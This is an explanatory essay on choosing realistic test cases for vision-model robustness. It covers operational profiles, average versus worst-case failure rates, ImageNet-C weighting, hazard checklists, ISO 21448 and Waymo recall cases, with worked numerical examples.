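# Choosing Realistic Test Cases for Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Models

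## What a robustness test of a vision model measures

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a description of what it shows. Carmakers use such models to find pedestrians, and radiologists use them to mark suspicious areas on a scan. A robustness test measures how often a model makes mistakes on images unlike its training images, such as photographs taken in fog, pictures with noise added by software, or 3D-rendered scenes. The choice of test images determines which failures the developers find, which of two models looks better, and what the developers then fix.

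### Tasks, test sets and distribution shift

The simplest task is image classification, in which the model scores each class in a fixed list (car, dog, chair) and answers with the highest-scoring one. The textbook chapter *Object Recognition* (Torralba, Isola and Freeman, 2024) defines the usual measure, top-1 accuracy, as the percentage of test images on which that answer matches the true label. Many uses also require knowing where objects are. A self-driving car, for example, must know where a person is to plan a path. In object detection, the model therefore also draws a box around each object. In segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel.

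These richer tasks need more elaborate scoring. A detected box commonly counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds one half. For segmentation, Torralba and colleagues prefer to average over classes, because road and sky fill most of a street scene and would outweigh small objects in a simple count of correctly labelled pixels. The score therefore depends on the weight given to each kind of content, even before anyone adds fog or noise.

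Developers fit a model to a training set of labelled images, then measure its accuracy on a separate test set, because a model can memorise its training images. Test images no longer count as unseen once developers have used them to tune the model, according to *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense. Even when developers keep the test set unseen, a small test error indicates good accuracy only on new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training set, as Miller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*. "Distribution" here means the mix of images that a source produces, including the objects, their proportions, the lighting and the lens.

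Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of images used to train a model and the mix it is later used on. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery gave the example of a model trained on pictures of Cambridge that starts to fail when there is snow on the ground. Shift can also occur when a camera maker updates its hardware or a once rare category becomes common. An ordinary test set can hide the problem. If every training photograph with grass and blue sky happens to contain a horse, a classifier can learn to predict horses from the grass and still score well on test photographs from the same source.

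Robustness tests therefore use other images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates natural shifts, which consist of unmodified photographs, from synthetic shifts, which researchers create by altering existing images. Synthetic shifts are precisely defined and easy to produce. The common corruption benchmarks, for instance, apply noise, blur and simulated weather to existing photographs. Researchers have to measure whether a model's results on synthetic shifts carry over to unmodified photographs.

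### Failure rates under two distributions

Let $p$ be the operating distribution, the mix of inputs a model $f$ meets in use. Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The failure rate of $f$ under $p$ is its expected error on inputs drawn from $p$:

$$R_p(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so $R_p(f)$ is the probability of a wrong answer, and accuracy is $1-R_p(f)$. For detection or segmentation, that task's own error replaces the bracketed term.

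Nobody can compute $R_p(f)$ exactly, since it covers images the camera has yet to take. Testers instead measure the share of failures in a sample. If the sample comes from $p$, this share approaches $R_p(f)$ as the sample grows. If it comes from some other test-case distribution $q$, the share approaches $R_q(f)$, and collecting more images from $q$ only makes the estimate of $R_q(f)$ more precise. Brown and colleagues describe this as the difference between variance and bias. More images reduce the variance, but they don't remove the bias caused by a test set with the wrong mix of images, and the tester doesn't know the direction of that bias. Brown and colleagues want test sets to reflect both the range of conditions and the likelihood of each, and they concede that testers may not fully know either.

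Having two failure rates also makes the word "robust" ambiguous. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. That is a sensible way to study what makes models robust, but a buyer who expects to meet only shifted images should still choose the second model, which is slightly more accurate on them.

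### Average case and worst case

$R_q(f)$ is an average, in which a rare kind of image counts for little. A worst-case test works differently. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) gives the usual formula, here in the notation above:

$$R_{p,\mathcal{A}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))\neq y\}\Big]$$

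$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of changes the tester allows, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. An image counts as a failure if even one allowed change makes the model answer incorrectly. The result therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester includes in $\mathcal{A}$, but not on how often each change occurs.

Testers use optimisation to find a change that makes the model fail. In the standard method, which Beery calls projected gradient ascent, a program works out how each pixel affects the model's error, adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases it, trims the total change back to the permitted size and repeats. The result is called an adversarial example. For instance, a model may classify a picture of a pig as an airliner even though the picture looks unchanged to a person. The search can miss changes that would cause an error, so a model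 that passes may still fail under a better search.

How far apart can the two kinds of test be? *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) puts the relation compactly: average-case robustness is the probability that the model's answer stays the same under random noise, while adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability falls short of one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the geometry for a linear model, one whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of a clean image, and suppose the model then errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

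$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 3,072 pixel values, and across that many values the noise adds up: a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54$ away from the original. The model gets 99% of those copies right, and yet there is an error more than 20 times closer than they are. The reason is that almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a plane that slices off even 1% of it has to pass close to the centre.

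Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues measured several networks and found that most test images fell close to the linear prediction. They concluded that the two research programmes study the same underlying weakness and that progress on one should help the other. An error rate of 10% in the same noise would put the nearest error at a distance of about 0.13, which is also much closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. A tester can therefore hardly judge from the existence of a nearby adversarial example alone whether ordinary noise causes errors one time in a hundred or one time in ten.

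Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of result, even where an attacker is unlikely, because the worst-case search may reveal vulnerabilities. That seems right as long as nobody reads the worst-case figure as a forecast. It suits a setting in which someone picks inputs to cause failures, rather than one in which fog happens to obscure the images.

### Validity, realism and frequency

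People who call a test image "unrealistic" may mean several different things. The most basic complaint is that the image is invalid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the task. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as some animal. An image is realistic if the model's camera could plausibly have produced it in the surroundings where the model works, and its frequency is how often the camera produces such an image there.

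An image can be valid without being realistic. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally altered picture of a dog that people still recognise. Inverting the dog's colours would produce such a picture. An image can also be realistic without being frequent. A camera watching a motorway could record a lorry lying on its side across every lane, and anyone could label the picture, but in most years no such accident will occur there. Finally, a realistic image can be invalid. A lens caked in mud produces realistic images, and on a farm vehicle they are frequent, but nobody can say what they show.

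The three defects affect a test differently. If an image is invalid, the tester counts a failure where there was no right answer. Torralba and colleagues, for example, ask whether a car made out of watermelon is a car, and whether a system that answers yes has made a mistake like any other. If an image is valid but unrealistic, the model's error is genuine but may never occur in use. If an image is infrequent, the error can occur in use. It should add little to an average, but a single such failure may still have very serious consequences.

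A little algebra separates the effects of frequency and realism. Sort the images by condition $c$ (clear, foggy and so on). Let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the shares of that condition in use and in the test, and let $e^p_c$ and $e^q_c$ be the model's failure rates on real images and on test images of that condition. Then

$$R_q(f)-R_p(f)=\sum_c (q_c-p_c)\,e^q_c+\sum_c p_c\,(e^q_c-e^p_c)$$

The first sum is the error from testing conditions in the wrong proportions. The second is the error from test images that are harder or easier than the real ones they represent, as when simulated fog confuses a model more than real fog does. A tester who knows the true proportions can remove the first error by reweighting the results. Removing the second requires real images or evidence about how the artificial ones compare with them. If the test omits a condition, $e^q_c$ is undefined for that condition, and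 reweighting cannot correct for the omission.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

In the following invented example, the second sum is zero, meaning that the test images represent real ones perfectly, and only the proportions vary. Models A and B perform equally well on clear images, but A performs better on noisy images and B on foggy ones.

| Images | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
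|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 2% |
| Foggy | 20% | 10% |
| Noisy | 10% | 30% |
| Equal shares of each | 10.7% | 14.0% |
| 90% clear, 9% foggy, 1% noisy | 3.7% | 3.0% |

Model A fails less often on a test with equal shares, but model B fails less often in a place where nine images in ten are clear and fog is nine times as common as noise. The models are the same in the last two rows, and only the mix of images differs.

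A's failure rate minus B's equals 0.10 times the share of fog minus 0.20 times the share of noise, so B is the better choice whenever fog is more than twice as common as noise. A larger share of clear images narrows the gap between the models but doesn't change which one is better. A team choosing between them therefore doesn't need exact weather statistics, as long as it knows whether the ratio of fog to noise is above or below two to one.

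Koh and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in real deployments, call a change like this one a subpopulation shift, because the same conditions appear in different proportions. They typically score a model by its worst condition, and under that rule A leads again, with 20% against 30%. This rule could suit someone who fears that a failing sensor will make images noisy for a whole week, but it is a poor guide to the number of mistakes in an ordinary year.

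A test set with equal shares of each condition can still be useful, provided testers don't report the plain average of the three rates as the failure rate in use. If they instead sampled images in their true proportions, with a separate sample for each model, they would need roughly 5,300 images per model before the gap of 0.7 points exceeded twice its standard error. Only about 53 of those images would be noisy, too few to estimate the failure rate on noisy images precisely. It is often better to test many images in each condition, publish the rate for each, and apply the operating shares afterwards. Brown and colleagues likewise suggest measuring performance on subsets when the likelihood of the conditions is uncertain.

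### Two kinds of limited capacity

"Limited capacity" here means both that developers cannot remove every failure and that testers cannot try every image. These limits make the mix of test cases much more important.

A network of a given size and training has limited capacity, so developers who train it against conditions that never arise may make it less accurate on those that do. Brown and colleagues accept a similar trade-off when they prefer a model that tolerates larger perturbations even if it makes slightly more errors on the original test set.

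The other is the capacity of the people doing the testing. They have limited images, labels, physical trials and staff time, and whatever they use on one condition is unavailable for another. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied photographs that a camera had captured again from a screen or a print, which takes far more effort than altering a file. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly in their original form and ranked them by how poorly it did on synthetically corrupted copies. Testing only the riskiest 20% found, on average, 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. Ranking by the model's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would be expected to find about 20%. Even with the better ranking, a team that could test only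 a fifth of the images would have missed more than half of the print failures on average.

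## Stating the purpose of the test and the conditions of use

A team that can test only a small share of the possible images should decide what it wants to learn before it picks any. Suppose a railway plans to use a camera and a vision model to detect people and vehicles on the track at a level crossing. The railway may want to know how often the model will miss something next year, which faults to repair before installation, or which of two suppliers to choose. It may also worry about unforeseen objects or deliberate attempts to fool the camera. These purposes call for different test-case distributions, and unrealistic test cases often mislead because a team chose them for one purpose and used them for another.

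### Five purposes

Estimating a model's failure rate in use requires images from its operating distribution, such as frames recorded at the crossing at random times over a year. Sampling each condition separately and then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs also works.

A test meant to find faults to repair needs images on which the model is likely to fail. A team that suspects the model fails in low sun may take half the test images in those conditions, although the sun is low for only an hour or two a day. The failure rate on such a test mostly reflects how well the team guessed the model's weaknesses.

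When the railway compares two suppliers' models, it should test both on the same images. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart, so the team can concentrate on conditions where the models differ and apply the operating shares afterwards. Even a good ranking doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues distinguished benchmarking, which ranks several programs on a fixed collection of images, from validation, which tries to show that a program solves its task reliably even in difficult conditions. They consider benchmark collections unsuited to validation.

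The team can't sample unfamiliar inputs from a known distribution, because nobody knows how often a runaway horse or a collapsed marquee will end up on the track. It deliberately chooses cases outside its list of expected conditions, so the test can reveal unexpected failures but can't estimate a failure rate. Frequencies don't help in testing against an attacker either, so for that purpose the team needs to search for the worst case.

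A team can use one pool of images for several purposes if it records how it chose each image. It can then estimate the failure rate from the randomly chosen images alone and use the rest to guide repairs to the model.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced the same choice before neural networks became common. Musa (1999), a software reliability engineer, defined an operational profile as the complete set of a program's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In an example about a telephone service, an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered has probability 0.17, and a fax call has probability 0.15. For a vision model, the entries would be conditions such as "clear night" or "fog at dawn", and the profile would coarsely describe the operating distribution $p$.

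Operational testing draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures. Debug testing targets the inputs that testers expect to fail. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) asked which method leaves a program more reliable once testers have repaired every failure they found. Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by their chance of finding at least one failure. One school of software development had largely dropped debug testing, which deeply disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software, but neither side had convincing evidence.

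### When more repairs do not help

Frankl and colleagues avoid the word "fault", because two programmers may repair the same failure in different ways and thereby remove different sets of errors. They use "failure region" for a set of failing inputs that a single change to the program removes. Let $q_i$ be the probability that an input in use falls in region $i$, and $d_i$ the probability that one debug test falls in it. The region escapes $T$ independent tests with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, so after testing and repair the expected failure rate is

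$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^T$$

Operational testing is the special case in which every $d_i$ equals $q_i$. If the program has only one failure region, debug testing is better whenever $d>q$. If the budget allows fewer debug tests ($T_D$) than operational tests ($T_R$), and $d$ and $q$ are small, debug testing is better when $dT_D>qT_R$. With many regions, however, debug testing can have high detection rates for regions that rarely cause failures in operation.

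In an invented example, the crossing model has one large weakness, low sun, which causes failures on 1% of inputs in use, and 100 small weaknesses, each of which causes failures on 1 in 100,000 inputs. The total failure rate is 1.1%. Each test a debug tester runs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting each of the 101 weaknesses. Both testers run 200 tests.

| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
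| Chance that the first test fails | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Expected number of weaknesses repaired | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 0.90% | 0.23% |

The debug tester makes many more repairs but ends up with a model that fails almost four times as often. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testing repeatedly appears to succeed while reliability hardly improves.

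A tester with good intuition about small weaknesses can find more failures and still be less likely to meet a reliability target. In one example, a program has a large failure region with a rate of 1% and five small ones with a rate of 0.1% each, and the total rate must be brought down to 1% or less. The debug tester divides the inputs into six groups, one around each region, and runs one test per group. In each group with a small region, half of the possible tests would expose it. This tester has a 97% probability of finding at least one failure, against 9% for six operational tests, but only a 4.1% probability of meeting the target, against 5.8%, because only one of the debug tests can hit the large region, while any of the six operational tests can. Debug testing still leaves a slightly lower average remaining failure rate (1.24% against 1.44%), so the better method depends on whether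 the buyer cares about the average or the target.

The number of tests matters too. Frankl and colleagues describe another program, with one failure region of rate 0.1% and 19 of rate 0.01%, and a debug method that is good at finding the large region but rarely finds the others. After 400 tests, debug testing gives a lower expected failure rate than operational testing, 0.226% against 0.250%. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 operational testing is better, at 0.07% against 0.19%. With the total detection rate fixed, making a method better at finding a rare failure region than a more common one never helps. A tester should aim entirely at the most common region if there is only one test, and spread the effort almost evenly across regions if there are very many.

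Debug testing is also useful. Operational testing will almost never encounter a failure that occurs once in ten million inputs, so someone who needs to remove such failures has to look for them. However, debug tests cannot demonstrate how reliable the result is. Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a failure only by its frequency, not its severity, although they note that the same reasoning can apply separately to each class of severity. Severity would matter a great deal at a level crossing, where missing a pedestrian is far worse than missing a plastic bag.

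Their assumption about repairs is harder to apply to vision models. In their calculations, a repair removes one failure region completely and creates no new failures, whereas retraining a network of limited capacity may reduce its accuracy on other inputs. Worthless repairs are therefore even less attractive for vision models than in their calculations, where such repairs waste only effort.

### Operational testing for neural networks

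Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied this argument to neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They object that methods for finding adversarial examples ignore the operational profile and probably waste much of the test budget on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare. They cite a 1984 IBM study of conventional software, in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear.

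Zhao and colleagues propose looking for "operational adversarial examples", which lie where the profile assigns high probability. These are all realistic, but a realistic adversarial example doesn't qualify if the model will rarely receive similar inputs. They include only changes that arise without malice, since an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

The proposed method is a loop:

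1. Learn the operational profile and build a data set that follows it. Training data are a poor substitute, because developers often collect them in equal amounts per class.
2. Pick starting images that are both common in use and likely to lie near errors.
3. Alter each starting image to produce an error, while keeping the result natural.
4. Retrain the model on the errors.
5. Estimate the reliability of the retrained model, and return to step 2 if it falls short.

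Steps 2 and 3 combine the two older approaches. Sampling faithfully from the profile finds errors slowly, so the method also follows the gradient, as the standard search for adversarial examples does. However, no profile gives a probability for every individual image. At best, a team can estimate the share of a small group of similar images, and Zhao and colleagues use a measure of naturalness as a substitute for frequency within the group. This is a reasonable stopgap, but a natural-looking image can still be rare, so the method must rely mainly on the estimate of group shares.

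Zhao and colleagues published the loop as a research plan, without experiments, so they argue for weighting the search by use but do not measure the gain. Step 5 also needs its own evidence, because the errors collected in steps 2 and 3 come from a deliberately biased search. For this reason, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat assessment as a separate kind of testing in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They observe that existing test generators that account for the data distribution still aim to find as many adversarial examples as possible, which does not produce an estimate of reliability.

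### Writing down the conditions of use

All of this presupposes that somebody has described the conditions of use. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls it a fundamental statistical principle to characterise a population before studying it, including its infrequent and exceptional members. For the level crossing, a first description could look like this:

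| Factor | What to record | Possible source of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Track, approach roads, background, signs | Site survey |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, street lamps, headlights | Sun tables, lamp schedule |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, lying snow | Nearest weather station |
| Camera | Height, lens, exposure, dirt, vibration | Maintenance records |
| Objects | Cars, lorries, cyclists, wheelchair users, animals | Traffic count |

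The table should describe conditions specifically enough for two people to sort the same image into the same row, using labels like "the far barrier is invisible from the camera" rather than "bad weather". It should also list conditions outside the intended use. If staff close the crossing during heavy snow, the model doesn't need to work then, and the team can use those tests for other conditions.

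Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations, more than most teams can photograph. Sixteen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values at least once, so a team can use them to look for faults that arise from two conditions together. They cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because they give common and rare pairs equal weight.

A team also cannot calculate how often conditions occur together from the share of each condition. Suppose fog covers the crossing for 2% of the year and dawn accounts for 8% of it. Multiplying the two gives 0.16% for fog at dawn, but if half of all fog occurs at dawn, the true share is 1%, about six times as much. A team that multiplies the shares would run too few tests for fog at dawn, when early commuters cross the track.

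### Hazard analysis for vision

A team can only list conditions it thinks of. Chemical engineers prompt their thinking with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts divide a plant into parts and apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" or "reverse", to every property of every part. Zendel and colleagues adapted this method to computer vision.

The experts divide the path of light to the program into seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air or water), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These locations have 52 parameters in total. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations, some meaningless and others with several interpretations. After a year, the experts had 947 entries.

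One entry combines the intensity of a light source with "more". The source is brighter than expected and overexposes the objects it lights. Another combines the reflectance of objects with "close". A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected, so its reflections are larger and the algorithm mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. A third combines the positions of objects with "spatial periodic". Similar objects stand in a regular pattern and the algorithm confuses one with another, as might happen with fence posts beside the track.

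Zendel and colleagues then checked whether the list identifies difficult images. They used stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance by matching points in pictures from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries to be relevant to this task and looked for them in three well-known test sets. They found 34 hazards in one set of indoor scenes, 57 in its successor and 76 in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Even KITTI covered only about a quarter of the relevant entries. Effects of several light sources, of the medium and of the sensor were often missing from all three.

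The experts also outlined where hazards occurred in the images. Six stereo algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors per pixel inside the outlines as in the whole image, and the ratio exceeded one for every algorithm on every test set. Boxes of the same size in random places gave error rates close to those of the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the result. The KITTI figures are less dependable because the true distances were missing for more than half of the pixels. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017) repeated the exercise with nine algorithms on five test sets and again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult. The checklist now has over 1,000 entries, according to the dissertation *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

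The checklist is good for finding omissions, which reweighting cannot repair, as the algebra of the two failure rates showed. But it doesn't include how often each hazard occurs. A test set that covers 70% of the relevant hazards may still leave out the one that occurs every morning, so a team has to add the frequencies from its own site.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a standard for failures of this kind, ISO 21448. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without a component breaking, such as when a camera system misreads its surroundings. The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition in June 2022 to replace a preliminary version from 2019 (ISO, 2022). A second edition is in preparation, and ISO (2026) lists 3 July 2026 as the start of the working-draft stage.

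The ISO standard distinguishes a weakness in a system from the triggering condition that exposes it. In its example, a car's automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The weakness is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led the system to misidentify that sign. A test case that specifies only "road signs" would be too broad, because the system passes thousands of them without braking and randomly chosen signs might never reproduce the fault. The team has to find out what was special about that sign, such as its height, reflection or position on a bend.

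ISO asks developers to identify potential weaknesses and triggering conditions, then judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable. According to BSI's *Driving safety forward*, developers must find suitable test cases for the weaknesses and their triggering conditions in the verification phase. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Known scenarios suit debug testing because developers can stage them. Unknown scenarios can only occur in traffic that the developers didn't arrange, which is one reason for long test drives.

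The standard also defines an operational design domain, the written conditions of use, as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These can concern place, time, the environment or the system itself, including the vehicle's speed. The operational design domain sets the limits of intended use, and an operational profile adds how often each condition occurs within them. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to cybersecurity threats, so a developer concerned about attacks needs a different standard and different tests.

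### Photographs from the people who use the system

The most direct way to get the right mix of images is to take them from actual users. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People for Testing* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a set of 8,900 photographs taken by blind people who wanted to know what was in front of their phones. Crowdworkers marked which of 200 object categories each photograph showed. The categories come from ImageNet, the large collection of web photographs that many classifiers are trained on.

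The flaws in these photographs probably differ from those a laboratory would choose. Of the 7,147 images with quality information, 5,193 have at least one flaw. Poor framing affects 3,755 images, blur 2,528 and rotation 1,112, while only 320 are too bright, 287 too dark and 169 obscured by something such as a finger. People who cannot see the screen understandably often cut off part of an object, but a tester who starts from a list of camera faults could easily overlook poor framing.

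Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers and compared their accuracy on flawed and clean photographs. Obscured images caused the largest average loss, 17.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for poor framing. But multiplying each loss by the number of images with that flaw gives roughly 280 extra errors per model from poor framing and only about 30 from obstruction. The calculation is rough, because one photograph can have several flaws and 169 obscured images are few for a reliable estimate, but these problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

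The listed flaws also explain only part of the difficulty. The best classifier reached 87.0% on ImageNet, 59.7% on the clean VizWiz photographs and 51.8% on the flawed ones. The ImageNet figure covers more categories and uses a different scoring rule, but most of the drop occurred on clean photographs. A team that tested only blur, darkness and similar flaws would have missed much of what makes these users' pictures hard.

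VizWiz-Classification is not a random sample of what blind users photograph. Bafghi and Gurari started with 39,189 images and kept those in which people had named a suitable object in at least two of five captions. This step helps make the test cases valid, but it probably removes many of the worst photographs and certainly removes objects outside the 200 categories. The failure rate therefore applies only to recognisable pictures of objects in those categories. A company that builds an app for blind people would also have to count how often its users send other pictures.

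### Failures in familiar conditions

Two recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, suggest that systems with a lot of real-world experience can fail in ordinary situations too. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It slowed down but did not stop, and drove into the water. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was injured (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May.

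*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that the car had detected potentially impassable flood water. The failure it describes was in the car's response to the water, so the vision model might have passed a test that covered only recognising flooded roads. Separate tests of floods and of fast roads would not necessarily expose the defect either, because it involves the combination of a flooded lane and a higher-speed road.

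The second recall concerned motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report attributes the Bay Area events to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how much perception contributed. Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

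Any sensible list of driving conditions would include floods and roadworks. Waymo had advance information about some of the construction zones because they were planned. Its test team would therefore have gained little from stranger images unless the team also tested how the whole vehicle responds to these ordinary conditions at the speeds it encounters them.

In both cases, Waymo first changed the conditions of use. After the flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, and it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. It also restricted motorway driving until new software was ready in June. Such restrictions remove a condition from the operating distribution without making the model better at handling it. This can be the best choice for a team with a small budget, if the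 team can predict when the condition will occur.

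## Choosing image perturbations

A railway that wants to test its level-crossing camera in fog may have to wait months for enough foggy mornings, but it can alter its existing photographs in seconds. The team must then decide which perturbations to apply, how strong to make them and how much each should count in the final score. The usual starting point is ImageNet-C, a public set of corrupted photographs that comes with all three decisions already made.

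### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
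| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption imitates an effect that has a physical or technical cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, for example, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Every corruption has five severities, so each photograph yields 75 altered versions. The software also varies the details where possible, so no two images have the same fog cloud.

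Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares this with the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog often hides an object, but a change in brightness rarely does.

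They also define a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images from every term before dividing. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy dropped slightly more between clean and corrupted images. These scores are now outdated, but benchmarks from 2026 still reuse the corruption types or the five-step severity scale.

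### The list, the weights and the severity scale

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world, but their benchmark gives each of its 15 types the same weight. Noise accounts for 20% of the score because three of the types are noise, and adding a fourth would have raised its share to 25%.

How much the choice of corruptions affects the ranking depends on the models being compared. In their results, VGG-19 with batch normalisation scores 81.6% against ResNet-18's 84.7% (lower is better), and it wins on 12 of the 15 corruptions. ResNet-18 is better on glass blur, elastic stretching and pixelation. If these three were weighted equally with one another, and so were the other 12, the three would have to make up about 54% of the test before ResNet-18 came first. Few cameras work in such conditions,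 so this ranking is fairly safe.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes the weights, in a way that is easier to overlook. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. Any baseline does put the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice can decide which model wins. In this invented example, the baseline gets 50% of the brightness images and 90% of the noise images wrong:

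| | Brightness errors | Noise errors | Plain average | Average after dividing by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 45% | 63.3% |
| Model B | 40% | 48% | 44% | 66.7% |

Model B has the lower plain average, and dividing by the errors of an always-wrong baseline would keep that ranking. Model A has the lower average after the actual division because each point of error on brightness counts 1.8 times as much as a point on noise. Nothing about the camera justifies that factor. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average beside the mCE, so readers can at least see whether the two agree.

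The severity scale is a third free choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their five levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing" and count them all equally. The levels don't correspond to metres of visibility or hours per year, so fog at level 3 is not necessarily as common, or as damaging, as blur at level 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Researchers who apply the same noise in memory, without that compression, can get different error rates, especially for fine-grained corruptions.

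### Corruptions that follow the depth of a scene

ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore depth. Its motion blur smears a distant hill as much as a nearby fence post, although a moving camera would smear the post more. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces 20 corruptions, 17 of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

Their fog follows the standard optical model. If $R(u)$ is the clean colour at pixel $u$, $d(u)$ the distance to the object there and $A$ the colour of the fog-lit air, the foggy image is

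$$I(u)=R(u)\,t(u)+A\,(1-t(u)),\qquad t(u)=e^{-\beta d(u)}$$

A larger $\beta$ means thicker fog. With $\beta=0.05$ per metre, 61% of the light from a person 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% of the light from a barrier at 60 metres. A fog effect applied equally across the image that hid the barrier would also hide the person, and the team would record a failure that real fog of that density might not cause.

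To simulate motion blur, the software turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves an imaginary camera through it and combines the views. To simulate defocus, it splits the scene into layers by distance and blurs each layer by a different amount. Ordinary photographs have no depth measurements, but a second neural network can estimate depth. On 1,280 test images, the correlation between a model's errors with estimated depth and its errors with true depth was 0.79.

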